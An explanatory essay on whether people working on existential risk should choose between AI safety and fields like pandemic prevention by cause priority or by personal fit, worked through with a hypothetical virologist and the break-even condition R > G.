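# Personal fit and comparative advantage in choosing between AI safety and other existential risk work

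## The choice and the quantities it depends on

People who want to reduce existential risk have to choose a risk to work on, and the one they rank highest is not always the one they would be best at working on. A hypothetical virologist, fifteen years past her doctorate, runs a group that sequences waste water to catch unfamiliar viruses early. She is good at the job and knows the officials who would act on a warning. But she now thinks artificial intelligence is the larger danger, partly because of its effect on her own field. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that researches careers for people who want to do good, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience argued that AI is already passing critical thresholds in what it can do in biology. She has to decide whether to leave biosecurity for AI safety.

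Her answer turns on two ratios, one describing the two fields and one describing her.

### The risks she might work on

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* illustrates why people single these risks out by comparing a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everyone. The second war is about 1% worse if only people alive today count, but far worse if later generations count too, because they would never exist.

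A cause is a problem that someone might work on, and AI safety is the one that attracts the virologist. Its aim is to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe. Technical work tries to get systems to pursue the goals their developers intend (alignment) or to restrain systems that do not (control). Policy work includes efforts to stop small groups from using AI to seize power. 80,000 Hours ranks these problems highest.

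Pandemic prevention, her present field, ranks close behind. The main existential worry is an engineered disease, which could spread more widely and kill a larger share of those infected than any natural disease. The defences are fairly concrete and include early detection in waste water, stockpiles of protective equipment, ultraviolet light to sterilise indoor air, and fast vaccines.

Nuclear war is the older alternative, and people work on it through arms control, diplomacy and research on how crises escalate. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) made it part of the wider problem of conflict between great powers. Climate change also appears on such lists, though 80,000 Hours interprets the scientific consensus as suggesting that it would do enormous damage but probably not end civilisation.

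These causes overlap. In 2026 the *Opportunities Board* of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, advertised a job for a scientist to study the safety of AI models for biology, and listed it under both AI safety and biosecurity. A virologist might want to consider that job before assuming she must choose only one field. It still helps to treat the two fields separately in the calculations.

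### What one more worker adds

Knowing which risk is larger does not settle where she would achieve more. For that she needs the marginal impact of work in each field: the good done by one more worker, given everyone already working on the problem. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits this quantity into three factors. Scale is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Solvability is the fraction of the remaining problem that people would solve if they doubled the effort. Neglectedness depends on how much effort there is already, since a newcomer adds 1% to a field of a hundred people and only 0.01% to a field of ten thousand. Written as ratios, the factors multiply and the middle terms cancel:

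good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort ÷ extra person)

As a made-up example, suppose 1,000 people work on a problem, doubling their number would solve a tenth of it, and solving all of it would cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. One more person would then increase the effort by 0.1%, solve about 0.01% of the problem, and reduce the risk by about 0.001 percentage points.

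Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so returns diminish. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* offers the rule of thumb that if two problems are similar in scale and one gets ten times the resources, progress on that one is roughly ten times harder.

The cause gap, *G*, is the marginal impact of a typical worker in AI safety divided by that of a typical worker in the other cause. It can differ from the ratio between the risks because it also depends on how solvable each problem is and how many people already work on it. If AI were ten times as dangerous as pandemics and just as solvable, but had twice as many people working on it, *G* would be 10 × 1 × ½, or 5. In October 2025 Ajeya, in *Ajeya’s quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, put existential risk at roughly 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology. She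 still suggested that a number of generalists should move from AI to biosecurity, which she thought was much more neglected and had more straightforward work available.

*G* also depends on how broadly each cause is defined. The 80,000 Hours framework warns that narrow problems tend to rate better than broad ones. Malaria, for example, looks better than "global health" because it is an unusually promising part of it. The same problem arises with AI safety. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, but elsewhere it counts fewer than 10,000 working on AI risks of every kind. Comparing the smaller field with the whole of pandemic preparedness would favour the smaller field because of how the causes were defined.

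### Personal fit and the break-even point

*G* describes typical workers, but the virologist is not typical in either field. 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* defines a person's fit for a job as their long-run productivity in it divided by the average productivity of the other people likely to take it. A person with a fit of 2 is twice as productive as that average.

Because this definition concerns long-run output, she should judge her fit for AI safety by how well she would do after retraining, not by how lost she would feel in the first month. Nor is present enthusiasm the same as fit. The essay *Personal fit is different from the thing that you already like* (2024) describes people who had studied a problem, felt motivated to work on it and concluded that their fit must be very good.

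Because fit is measured against "other people likely to take the job", the same ability can give someone a fit of 2 in a field with weak candidates and 0.5 in a field with strong ones. Where a few people produce much of the output, the average is well above the median, so most workers have a fit below 1. For the calculation to be correct, the "typical worker" in *G* must have a fit of exactly 1.

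80,000 Hours then treats fit as a multiplier:

total impact = average impact of the option × personal fit

It applies the same multiplier to career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that raise a person's later impact. Someone who excels tends to gain more of all of these.

The rule for choosing follows in two steps. Let an average worker in biosecurity do 1 unit of good, so that an average worker in AI safety does *G* units. The virologist would then do 1 × (her fit for biosecurity) if she stays and *G* × (her fit for AI safety) if she leaves. Staying is better when the first product is larger. Divide both sides by her fit for AI safety, and the condition becomes

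*R* > *G*, where *R* = fit for the other cause ÷ fit for AI safety

*R* is her fit ratio. When *R* equals *G* she is at the break-even point, and both choices do equal expected good.

Suppose *G* is 5, she is twice as good as average in biosecurity, and she would be half as good as average in AI safety. Then *R* is 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4. Staying yields 2 units and leaving yields 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so AI safety wins narrowly, even though she would go from being one of the better people in her field to one of the weaker ones. Small changes in her prospects in AI safety reverse the result:

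| Fit for biosecurity | Fit for AI safety | *R* | Good done if she stays | Good done if she leaves (*G* = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 8 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Her fit for biosecurity is the same in every row, so knowing that she is very good at her current work is not enough to make the choice. 80,000 Hours gives a simpler example, in which someone expects to be average in one option and in the top 30% in another, where the top 30% produce twice the average. The second option can then be better even if the first is up to twice as valuable in general, which is the same condition with *R* at 2.

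*A pseudo mathematical formulation of direct work choice*, an earlier attempt to formalise the choice between AI and biological risk, correctly separates the size of each risk from what one person could do about it. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that AI is about three times as dangerous as biological risk, and suggests that anyone with more traction on biological risk should probably work there. If impact is the product of these two quantities, that bar is too low, and the person would need more than three times as much traction on biological risk as on AI.

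80,000 Hours also has a scoring system in which every two points represent a factor of ten, so the comparison is made by adding points. A *G* of 5 is worth about 1.4 points. The organisation regards a difference of three points (a little over thirtyfold) or fewer between problems as something of a close call. Its rubric for fit gives 4 points to a potential world leader in a field and 2 to a reasonable match, which implies an *R* of 10 for a potential world leader in biosecurity who is a reasonable match for AI safety. Those point values are a scoring convention, not measurements.

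### What has to be true of the person

Arguments about *R* often rely on evidence about something else, the most familiar being evidence that people differ from one another. 80,000 Hours cites a study of expert performance in which the most prolific tenth of workers produced around half of all contributions. This large spread does not show that anyone has a high *R*. If the virologist would be three times as productive as average in both biosecurity and AI safety, her *R* would be 1, and any *G* above 1 would favor AI safety.

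*R* depends on how much one person's fit differs between causes. Her knowledge of viruses and her contacts in health agencies may count for little in AI safety, but her ability to run a team, write clearly and pick a good research question would probably be useful there too. The more of her success she owes to these general abilities, the closer *R* is to 1.

She can act only on the predictable difference, which is the part of a difference in performance that she could know before taking the job. Say her fit for AI safety will turn out to be either 0.1 or 0.9, and she thinks the two equally likely. Her expected fit is 0.5, as in the example above, so leaving still looks slightly better than staying (2.5 units against 2). If she leaves, the result will be either 0.5 units or 4.5. If she could learn which before resigning, she would stay in the first case and leave in the second, for an average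 of 3.25 units. That is 0.75 more than she expects from leaving without knowing, so 0.75 units is the most that a trial project could be worth to her. Real trials give weaker signals. Even the best selection tests employers use correlate only about 0.4 with performance, according to 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you*.

### Other people, and three positions

So far the virologist has chosen as though nobody else would react. The condition *R* > *G* identifies what 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* calls her single-player advantage, the job in which she would do the most good on that assumption. Her comparative advantage is the job in which she adds most to the group's total, given other people's abilities and reactions, and it may be a different job. A related quantity is replaceability, the extent to which someone else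 would do the same work if she did not. The formula overstates the loss from leaving the waste-water group if a capable successor would take over, and it overstates the gain from taking the AI safety post if there is a strong runner-up.

People who accept all these definitions still give her different advice, and 80,000 Hours' own writing supports more than one answer. Its *Why read this guide?* suggests that the choice of problem could matter even more than how a person tackles it, while its list of problems says that someone may well have 100 times the impact in an opportunity that fits better.

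*Longtermists Should Work on AI* (Campos and Ace, 2022) defends the cause-first view that most people who place most moral value in the far future and put impact first should work on AI, even if their background is in biology. The fit-first view, one of two compared in *Two views on impact* (2026), is that a person should narrow the field to causes that look good from an impartial standpoint, then choose among them based on fit and unusual opportunities. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* presents the comparative-advantage view that people who want to do the most good should divide the work according to who is relatively best at what, so someone who ranks AI safety above biosecurity might still belong in biosecurity.

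## The case for choosing the cause first

People who favor choosing the cause first think the differences between problems are larger than the differences in how well one person would do working on them. 80,000 Hours still told visitors to its home page in August 2026 that their choice of problem is "probably the largest factor" in how much good they can do. Its *How to use your career to help reduce existential risk* also makes choosing which risks to focus on the first step.

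The gaps between problems can be large because scale, solvability and neglectedness multiply, so a tenfold difference in each makes a thousandfold difference overall. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who cofounded 80,000 Hours, estimates that resources go about 20 times as far among the world's poorest people as among the poor of a rich country, and that picking the best health programmes gains perhaps another factor of five. Someone working on one of those programmes would then do about 100 times as much good as someone working on a typical American social issue. Todd thinks AI safety is plausibly another 100 times better, since it receives under 1% as much investment as global health and the stakes are existential. On these figures, moving from an American social programme to AI safety would multiply a person's impact by 10,000, and hardly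 anyone is 10,000 times better at one job than at another.

This argument applies much less to the virologist, because she already works on an existential risk. The 2026 career guide from 80,000 Hours ranks engineered pandemics third, behind loss of control of AI and AI-enabled concentration of power, but describes the three as nearly tied. Even if the gap between social programmes and AI safety is huge, *G* could be close to 1 between AI safety and her own field. Anyone who wants her to move needs a separate argument that AI is a much higher priority than other existential risks.

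One such argument is about timing. 80,000 Hours explained in *80 000 hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus* that it decided to concentrate its effort on AI because it considers artificial general intelligence (AI that can learn roughly any task a person can) plausible by 2030. Another argument is about how much of the future depends on AI.

### AI and the rest of the future

Siméon Campos makes that second argument in *Longtermists Should Work on AI*, which Amber Dawn Ace wrote up from his ideas. He argues that someone who cares most about the far future would want humanity to survive, and would want whatever people value, such as knowledge or happy lives, to start growing sooner and grow faster. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, affects both. Campos sees three possibilities: it has the wrong goals and kills everyone, has goals different from ours but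 turns out benign, or has the right goals and speeds up the growth of whatever people value. Preventing pandemics would avert a disaster but would not bring that growth.

He also thinks the other risks are small, and that even Toby Ord greatly overrates the risk from biology by putting it at a third of the risk from AI. He argues that killing everyone is much harder than killing nearly everyone. A virus that infected the whole world and killed 99% of people would still leave about 70 million alive, and he thinks about 1,000 survivors could be enough for humanity to continue. To come close to causing extinction, a virus would probably have to spread unnoticed. Campos expected metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, to make that unlikely within a few years.

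Sequencing of this kind is the virologist's job. It gives Campos a reason to think the remaining risk is low, as long as people like her keep building the system. But she can't learn from it how much one more person would add to the effort, or how much her group would lose if she left.

He accepts that someone's skills might make a move to AI a mistake, but he expects this to be rare because the field can use so many kinds of people. His examples include political work, fundraising through a well-paid career, project management, coaching, design, and realistic fiction about AI. He also includes biologists, since research on evolution might help explain how training shapes an AI system, and so he extends his conclusion to most of them.

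Campos was more than 75% confident in all this and thought he was most likely to be wrong about how severe biological risk is. He went further in the comments, saying that if personal preferences played no part, at least 95% of people who share his concern for the far future, and probably about 99%, should work on AI.

Campos backed the 95% with a rough calculation. A commenter, Arepo, had suggested that humanity might have a 90% chance of recovering from a collapse of civilisation, which would make a collapse a tenth as bad as extinction. A 5% chance of collapse from biology would then count as 0.5 percentage points of existential risk. Campos put the risk from AI at 10% or more, at least twenty times as much, so he allotted about one person in twenty to biology.

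The calculation divides people in proportion to the risks, but that doesn't follow from the linear returns Campos said he was assuming for the first few thousand people. If each new worker achieves as much as the last, everyone does more good in whichever cause is ahead, however small its lead, so nobody should work on biology. A proportional split makes sense if each doubling of a field removes the same share of its risk, but then one person's best choice depends on how crowded the two fields already are.

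### Replies to the argument

In the most upvoted reply to the post, Tom Shlomi agreed that whether, when and how people build advanced AI will determine most of the value of the future. He still thought that someone very well suited to nuclear policy could reduce existential risk more by staying in that field than by working directly on AI. Humanity has to survive long enough to build AI, and a nuclear war or a pandemic would change the conditions in which people built it. Another commenter, Matt Sharp, pointed out that a nuclear-armed state might attack a rival that was about to deploy a very powerful AI system, in which case nuclear policy would be part of making AI go well.

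Campos answered that he didn't believe nuclear war or engineered disease could literally cause extinction, and he asked Shlomi for a scenario with probabilities. That is a fair request for most risks but a poor test for biological ones because, as Ben Stewart replied, a detailed public account of how a disease could kill everyone might help someone cause it. The lack of published scenarios is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

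Gideon Futerman objected that Campos had considered only the size of the risks. In his hypothetical example, AI is 100 times as likely as biology to cause a catastrophe but 10,000 times less tractable (solvable), so the same effort does 100 times more good in biology. Campos agreed that a difference of two or three orders of magnitude in tractability could cancel AI's lead, but thought it unlikely. Thomas Kwa added that differences this large are rare. His essay on the subject, listed on the EA Forum's *Tractability* page, puts most problems within a hundredfold range of tractability under certain assumptions. That range excludes Futerman's 10,000-fold difference, but if AI is only three or ten times as dangerous as biology, a difference within the range could still make biology the better choice.

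Kwa and Futerman were discussing how tractable a problem is for people in general, while Shlomi meant how tractable it is for one person. The virologist could make far more progress on pandemics than on AI even if an average worker would make the same progress on both. Campos answers this with his list of jobs, and whether that answer succeeds depends on how well she would do them.

Other critics doubted that anyone can estimate *G* well enough to rely on it so heavily. The commenter MathiasKB largely shared Campos's view of the other risks, but thought that whatever matters most for the future is probably something nobody's model includes. Campos replied that uncertainty shouldn't stop people from comparing expected values, and that if one option looks many times better than the rest, it should still get nearly all the resources.

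That reply works if the errors in the estimates are as likely to favour one cause as another. The blogger titotal (2026) explains in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* why they may not be. When people rank causes using noisy estimates, the top cause is often there partly because it was overestimated. This effect, called the optimiser's curse, is worst for the causes with the most uncertain estimates. Since estimates of AI risk are high and very uncertain, the true *G* is probably smaller than the one a cause-first reasoner starts with. How much smaller depends on how noisy the estimates are, which is hard to know.

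### Equal fractions or equal percentage points

Even if everyone agreed on the size of each risk, they could still disagree by more than a factor of ten about where one person should work. *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* shows why.

In the model, each risk has a probability *p* of ending the world, and the risks are independent. Humanity survives only if it escapes all of them, so the chance of survival, *S*, is the product of the separate chances of escape:

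*S* = (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × (1 − *p*₃) …

A person who spends a whole career on one risk lowers its probability from *p* to *p* − *d*. That replaces the factor (1 − *p*) with (1 − *p* + *d*) and leaves the other factors alone. The new chance of survival is

*S* × (1 − *p* + *d*) ÷ (1 − *p*) = *S* × (1 + *d* ÷ (1 − *p*))

*S* is the same whichever career the person picks, so the best choice is to work on the risk with the highest *d* ÷ (1 − *p*). That work gives the largest proportional rise in the chance of survival.

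Dividing by (1 − *p*) gives more weight to reducing large risks. Work on pandemics helps only if AI doesn't destroy humanity anyway, which becomes less likely as the risk from AI grows. In the post's example, the risk is 90% from AI and 10% from biology, so someone would have to take nine times as many percentage points off the biological risk as off the AI risk to justify working on biology (0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9).

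Less extreme numbers illustrate the disagreement. If AI has a 25% chance of ending the world and pandemics have a 2% chance, the probability of surviving both is 0.75 × 0.98, or 73.5%.

The first assumption is that a group of workers could cut either risk by 1% of its present size. In AI, they would lower the risk from 25% to 24.75%, which raises the chance of survival by 0.245 percentage points. In pandemics, they would lower it from 2% to 1.98%, which raises the chance of survival by 0.015 points, about one-sixteenth as much.

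Now assume the same group could cut either risk by 0.1 percentage points. Cutting AI risk to 24.9% raises the chance of survival by 0.098 percentage points, and cutting pandemic risk to 1.9% raises it by 0.075. AI's advantage falls to about 1.3 to 1. One person would achieve far less than this group, but the ratios stay the same.

The ratios do change with the estimate of AI risk. The 80,000 Hours guide cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a chance of just over 5% to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, and it quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as giving 25% to things going "really, really badly". With pandemics held at 2%, the model gives these values of *G*:

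| Risk from AI | *G* if a worker cuts either risk by the same fraction | *G* if a worker cuts either risk by the same number of percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6 | 1.03 |
| 25% | 16 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 441 | 9.8 |

Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly end the world should favour AI safety on either assumption, unless their fit for pandemic work is much better. For someone in the middle row, the choice of assumption matters more than anything else in the calculation. The virologist, whose *R* is 4, should leave if *G* is 16 and stay if it is 1.3, even if her view of how dangerous AI and pandemics are is the same in both cases.

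The assumption of equal fractions makes sense if a worker improves something that affects the whole risk, such as a method that makes every AI system slightly safer or a detector that catches slightly more outbreaks. The assumption of equal percentage points makes sense if each risk consists of many separate, equally likely routes to disaster, and a worker in either field can close one of them. AI would then have more routes than biology, but closing one would do about as much good in either field.

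These two assumptions could both be wrong. Let *f* be the fraction of pandemic risk that one worker removes, divided by the fraction of AI risk that one worker removes. In the middle row, *G* is 16.3 ÷ *f*. If a worker removes equal fractions of the two risks, *f* is 1. If a worker removes equal percentage points, *f* is 12.5, because the 25% AI risk is 12.5 times the 2% pandemic risk. If *f* were above 16.3, an average worker would do more good working on pandemics.

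Campos reasons as though *f* were close to 1, since he goes almost directly from the size of a risk to the value of working on it. Futerman's made-up example sets *f* at 10,000. Todd calls pandemics an unusually solvable problem and says that progress on AI risk is much harder to recognise and that people disagree radically about what to do. His comparison suggests that *f* is above 1 but doesn't show by how much, and crowding in either field would also change it. Whether the risk from AI is 15% or 25% gets more attention, but the value of *f* can easily change the answer more.

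The model may understate the case for AI because it treats every future in which humanity survives as equally good, whereas Campos expects well-designed AI to make the future much better. In the example, cutting AI risk by 1% multiplies the chance of survival by 1.0033. Work that made the surviving future 0.33% better on average would be worth as much, and AI safety work might do both.

The model also treats the risks as independent. If they are, its rule still works when the probabilities are uncertain, with averages in place of exact figures. A commenter on the post doubted that they are independent, because some unknowns, such as humanity's chance of recovering from a collapse, affect several risks together. AI may also make it easier to engineer a disease. Work that stopped AI systems from helping people do this would reduce both risks, but the model would count only one of the reductions.

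### Interchangeable workers and convenient conclusions

Even a small *G* can decide the matter if people are about equally good at work in either cause. Catherine Brewer's *Two views on impact* contrasts the fit-first view with a second view that relies partly on this idea. On the second view, a person should estimate the marginal returns to work on each cause and choose mostly on that basis. Fit still matters somewhat, but labour is largely interchangeable. In this report's terms, *R* is usually close to 1, so a *G* of only 1.3 would often be enough to favour AI.

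Brewer argues that people could do well in more causes than they suppose, partly because they often enjoy features of a job that exist in many fields, such as a close team, technical puzzles or quick feedback. A virologist, for example, may care more about running a small group that gets results every week than about viruses.

Brewer's other reason is that being in the top 5% of a field is enough if someone combines two or three skills. Loving the work might put them in the top 0.1%, but trying hard will probably get them into the top 5%. If two skills were unrelated, only one person in 400 would be in the top 5% at both. But a rare combination is valuable only where some job needs it. The advertised job on the safety of AI models for biology suggests that biology and AI are a promising pair. The virologist would be useful in that job because of her unusual background, though, which is a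 reason to think that her labour isn't interchangeable.

The second view also includes a warning about motives. People care about their friends' opinions, their job titles, prestige, where they live and what they find interesting. Brewer sees no mechanism that would make these line up with doing the most good. When someone decides that the job they would enjoy most is also the most useful one available, motivated reasoning is an obvious explanation. Campos is blunter about this. He doesn't object to people working on other risks for personal reasons, as long as they don't persuade themselves that they have the most impact there.

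The virologist has good reason to take this seriously, because staying lets her keep her seniority and her colleagues and avoid being a beginner again in her forties. She might therefore distrust her own estimate that *R* is 4 and halve it. But she can't know from suspicion alone whether halving is too much or too little, and some of her evidence, such as whether officials act on her group's warnings, doesn't depend on her feelings. The same suspicion applies to moving into AI, since a person whose friends all work on AI may find it convenient to conclude that they should work on it too.

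Brewer is undecided. Sometimes she thinks it's clearly false that following one's excitement always leads to the most impact. At other times she suspects that people are so confused about how to make the future go well that they may do better when they don't force themselves.

### Jobs for people without an AI background

Campos drew up his list of AI jobs in 2022. In a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, Todd cited a survey by 80,000 Hours of organisations it considers impactful. Many said they were short of people in operations, which includes management, hiring, accounting and finding offices. Todd also described a large shortage of people in communications and a huge need for people in policy and government. He thought people with no background in AI could enter such roles within a couple of months.

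Todd argued that the field has become broader. Technical alignment research is still important, but preventing a small group from using AI to seize power requires people who understand institutions and geopolitics. His example of someone who changed direction is Jess Whittlestone, a philosophy student at Oxford who wanted to study the mind. She went into evidence-based policy, then AI policy, and eventually led the AI policy team at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Todd says she became very interested in the work once she was good at it. Her story shows that present interests can be a poor guide to fit, but it is a success that Todd selected, so it can't show how often such moves go well.

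In 2015 or 2016, 80,000 Hours was telling people it was a good time to start working on AI, but Todd carried on building the effective altruism movement, partly because it suited his skills better and partly because he was still unsure about AI. He now says he almost wishes he had followed the advice, since many of those who did hold senior positions in the field.

The variety of jobs affects the calculation because a person's fit for AI safety should reflect the best role open to them, not just the role most like their current one. The virologist had imagined herself as a novice researcher, with a fit of 0.5. Suppose instead that she ran operations for an AI safety organisation, that an average person in that role does 80% as much good as the average AI safety worker, and that she would be 1.25 times as good as that average person. She would then do as much good as the average AI safety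 worker (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and her *R* would fall from 4 to 2.

The 80% belongs in the sum because a job she can do well may matter less than one she would do badly. Stefan Schubert objected that some jobs on Campos's list, such as building the effective altruism community or earning money to give away, can help with AI risk but aren't AI work as such. The same skills are useful in other causes. According to Todd, pandemic prevention mainly needs people who can build organisations and do engineering, and they don't have to be biologists. A good general manager might therefore have an *R* close to 1 and could choose a cause by *G* alone.

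The virologist manages well and also knows about viruses, so her *R* stays above 1 even when the operations job is an option. With AI risk at 25% and pandemic risk at 2%, an *R* of 4 would justify staying in pandemic work if the fraction of pandemic risk one worker removed were a little over four times the fraction of AI risk one worker removed. With an *R* of 2, it would have to be a little over eight times.

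## The case for letting personal fit decide

Biologists who ask for career advice are often told to work on pandemics instead of AI because they would be better at it. That advice comes from 80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver*, which mostly defends putting the cause first. The article also describes a person choosing between a senior post in international development policy and a junior one in emerging technology policy. The advisers recommended international development over AI because they thought this person would fit the senior post better and could contribute about 100 times as much in it.

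In the same article, 80,000 Hours guesses that work on existential risk does 10 to 100 times as much good as work on global poverty. At the top of that range, the two jobs would have been about equally valuable before accounting for fit. The gap between AI safety and pandemic prevention is probably far smaller, so a much smaller personal advantage could justify the virologist's decision to stay.

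### Why being good at the job matters

Fit matters most in fields where a few people produce much of the output, such as research and entrepreneurship. For the most uneven fields, 80,000 Hours suggests estimating someone's expected impact as the value of an outsized success multiplied by its probability, ignoring middling outcomes. Suppose an average worker in biosecurity or AI safety has a 1% chance of a major success over a career. If the virologist's chance is 2% in biosecurity and 0.5% in AI safety, her fit is 2 for biosecurity and 0.5 for AI safety, so her *R* is 4. Small differences between small probabilities can produce a large fit ratio, but they are very hard to detect because most people with a 2% chance of a major success never have one.

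80,000 Hours gives a less extreme example of a person in the top 30%, whose doubled output can make up for choosing an option half as valuable. Such a person is also harder to replace, which could add to the advantage.

The example assumes that the person will reach the top 30%. If that group produces twice the average, it accounts for 60% of all output, and everyone else produces about 0.57 times the average each. Someone with a 60% chance of reaching the top group has an expected fit of (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 0.57), or about 1.4. With a 40% chance, expected fit is about 1.1, hardly better than a random worker's fit of 1.

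80,000 Hours thinks that even slightly predictable differences in personal fit could matter a great deal, especially in fields where output is more unequal. If the top 10% of people in a field produce half of its output, they produce five times the field's average per person. Raising someone's chance of joining them from 10% to 20% then raises that person's expected fit, measured as output relative to the average, from 1 to 1.4.

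Success also brings contacts, credibility and money, which people can direct towards pressing problems. Isabelle Boemeke began as a fashion model. Experts told her that nuclear energy was necessary to tackle climate change but that they were afraid to promote it. She then used her social media following to promote it. 80,000 Hours doesn't normally recommend modelling, but thinks it could be the right choice for someone who fits it well enough.

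This is a good reason to excel at something, but a weaker reason to stay in the same field. A fashion model with a large following could have promoted pandemic prevention or AI safety instead. A graduate can reasonably choose a first job by fit and decide on a cause later. The virologist has already built her career capital and has to decide where to use it. Some of it, such as the trust of health officials, is most useful in her current field.

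People also tend to leave work they dislike. Success in most careers takes years and sometimes decades, so 80,000 Hours would almost never encourage anyone to pursue a career they dislike. How much quitting matters depends on what the person does next. On the earlier figures, the virologist does 2 units of good by staying in biosecurity and 2.5 by moving to AI safety. Suppose there is an even chance that she gives up on AI safety after two years of a twenty-year career. If she then does nothing useful, moving is worth only about 1.4 units on average. If she can return to her old job and do it equally well, moving is worth about 2.3 units, which still beats staying.

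### What the career guide now advises

In 2023, 80,000 Hours stopped updating the article with the top-30% example, and it now refers readers to its career guide. Todd spent most of a year revising the guide for publication as a book in May 2026. 80,000 Hours still describes the guide as cause-agnostic, even though the organisation now concentrates on AI.

The chapter on fit leaves out the top-30% example but still treats fit as a multiplier. 80,000 Hours would never recommend a high-impact job that someone would be bad at. It also advises people who don't know which of several promising options is best to usually pick the one that suits them best. 80,000 Hours' earlier chapter, *Which careers help the most people?*, makes fit the most important question once a person has specific options in mind. Anyone who might be in the top quarter of researchers on a topic relevant to a pressing problem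 has probably found one of their best options.

The advice to pick the best fit is meant for people who don't know which option is best, not for someone with good evidence that AI safety is ten times as valuable as the alternative.

The guide describes Jeff, a software engineer at Google whose later work was close to the virologist's. He gave large sums to charity for years and was sceptical about working on existential risks because progress was hard to measure. He then became convinced that there were practical ways to prevent a pandemic, even if there weren't for other risks such as AI. He joined the Nucleic Acid Observatory, now SecureBio, which builds systems to detect new pandemics early, including by monitoring wastewater. At first he wrote code and analysed data, but his management skills proved more useful and he came to lead the project.

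Jeff's story is good evidence that someone can fit biosecurity without being a biologist, but weaker evidence for choosing a cause by fit. AI safety organisations need programmers and managers too, so his *R* may have been close to 1. He seems to have changed his mind because he believed people could make progress on pandemics, which is a judgement about the cause.

### Fit and causes on one scale

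80,000 Hours' old scoring system, written mostly in 2017 and updated in 2019, put the two considerations on one scale, where every two points meant a tenfold difference in impact. An exceptional fit scored 4, a reasonable fit scored 2, and people who had no relevant skills or couldn't motivate themselves to work on the problem scored 0. An exceptional fit therefore meant about ten times as much impact as a reasonable one, and 100 times as much as the worst.

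This is the break-even rule in a different form. Someone should choose the other cause if their extra points for fit exceed AI safety's lead as a problem. Converting both differences from points back to ratios gives *R* > *G*. For someone who could be a world leader in another cause and would be a reasonable fit for AI safety, the results are:

| AI safety's lead in points | *G* | Better choice when *R* is 10 |
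|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | The other cause, by 3.2 times |
| 2 | 10 | Neither |
| 3 | 32 | AI safety, by 3.2 times |
| 4 | 100 | AI safety, by 10 times |

80,000 Hours had reasonable confidence in a ranking only when one problem led another by at least four points, or 100 times. Four points is also the largest difference that fit could make, so for a person who was exceptional in one field and hopeless in the other, fit could cancel any lead too small for the organisation to be confident in. In the virologist's case, a *G* of 5 is worth 1.4 points and an *R* of 4 is worth 1.2, so AI safety leads by 0.2 points, which is far too little to rely on.

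The scale probably understates how much a bad fit reduces someone's impact. 80,000 Hours warned in the same article that people who find an area totally demotivating will have almost no impact there, yet a score of 0 still gives them a tenth of the impact of a reasonable fit. The scale may overstate the importance of fit in other jobs. Someone who earns money to donate contributes cash rather than skills, so their talent for the cause matters less.

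80,000 Hours also warned that its scores exaggerated the differences between causes, with some problems coming out 10,000 times better than others. A very high score might be a mistake, and work on a problem that seems unimportant now might turn out to be unexpectedly useful. In its article on choosing a problem, 80,000 Hours suggested treating a 10,000-fold difference as more like 1,000-fold, which would cut a lead of eight points to six.

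If smaller leads shrank by the same proportion, a *G* of 5 would fall to about 3.3. The virologist, with her *R* of 4, should then stay. But her estimate of her own fit may be inflated too, and 80,000 Hours says people often overstate how predictable differences in performance are. Taking a quarter off her 1.2 points would reduce her *R* to about 2.8, making AI safety the better choice again. Shrinking both scores by the same proportion never changes which is larger, so a general appeal to modesty can't settle the choice. She would need a reason to think one estimate was more inflated than the other.

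The organisation no longer publishes such scores. Arden, its website director, explained on the EA Forum that the staff hadn't really been basing their views on the calculations, and that the numbers looked more precise than they were.

### Building a skill before choosing a cause

Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the charity evaluator GiveWell, starts from aptitudes, which are skills that a person can develop in many jobs and use in many causes. His examples include running organisations, research, and explaining ideas to a particular audience. One advantage is that people can find out fairly quickly how they are doing. A manager, for example, can see whether they are getting promotions and references. Whether a suitable job comes up in a chosen cause depends much more on luck, so failing to get one is weaker evidence about the person's ability.

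Karnofsky thinks the skill can be useful even if it never leads to a job on one of the most pressing problems. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, he points out that people who excel get to know others who excel and can encourage them to do good. They would never have met those people if they had been mediocre.

He gave more specific advice in *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, a 2023 essay on his blog, Cold Takes, for readers who already believed that AI could make this century the most important in history. He wrote that rushing into an AI job that is a mediocre fit is bad, and that it is better, if necessary, to stay out of AI-related jobs while building skills and waiting for a great fit. He also warned against seeing this as a time to be a hero, and recommended working intensely but at a sustainable pace.

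This advice carries some weight because Karnofsky shares the cause-first camp's concern about AI. But he is mostly advising people on when to enter the field, and someone who follows his advice may still enter it later, when they are better prepared.

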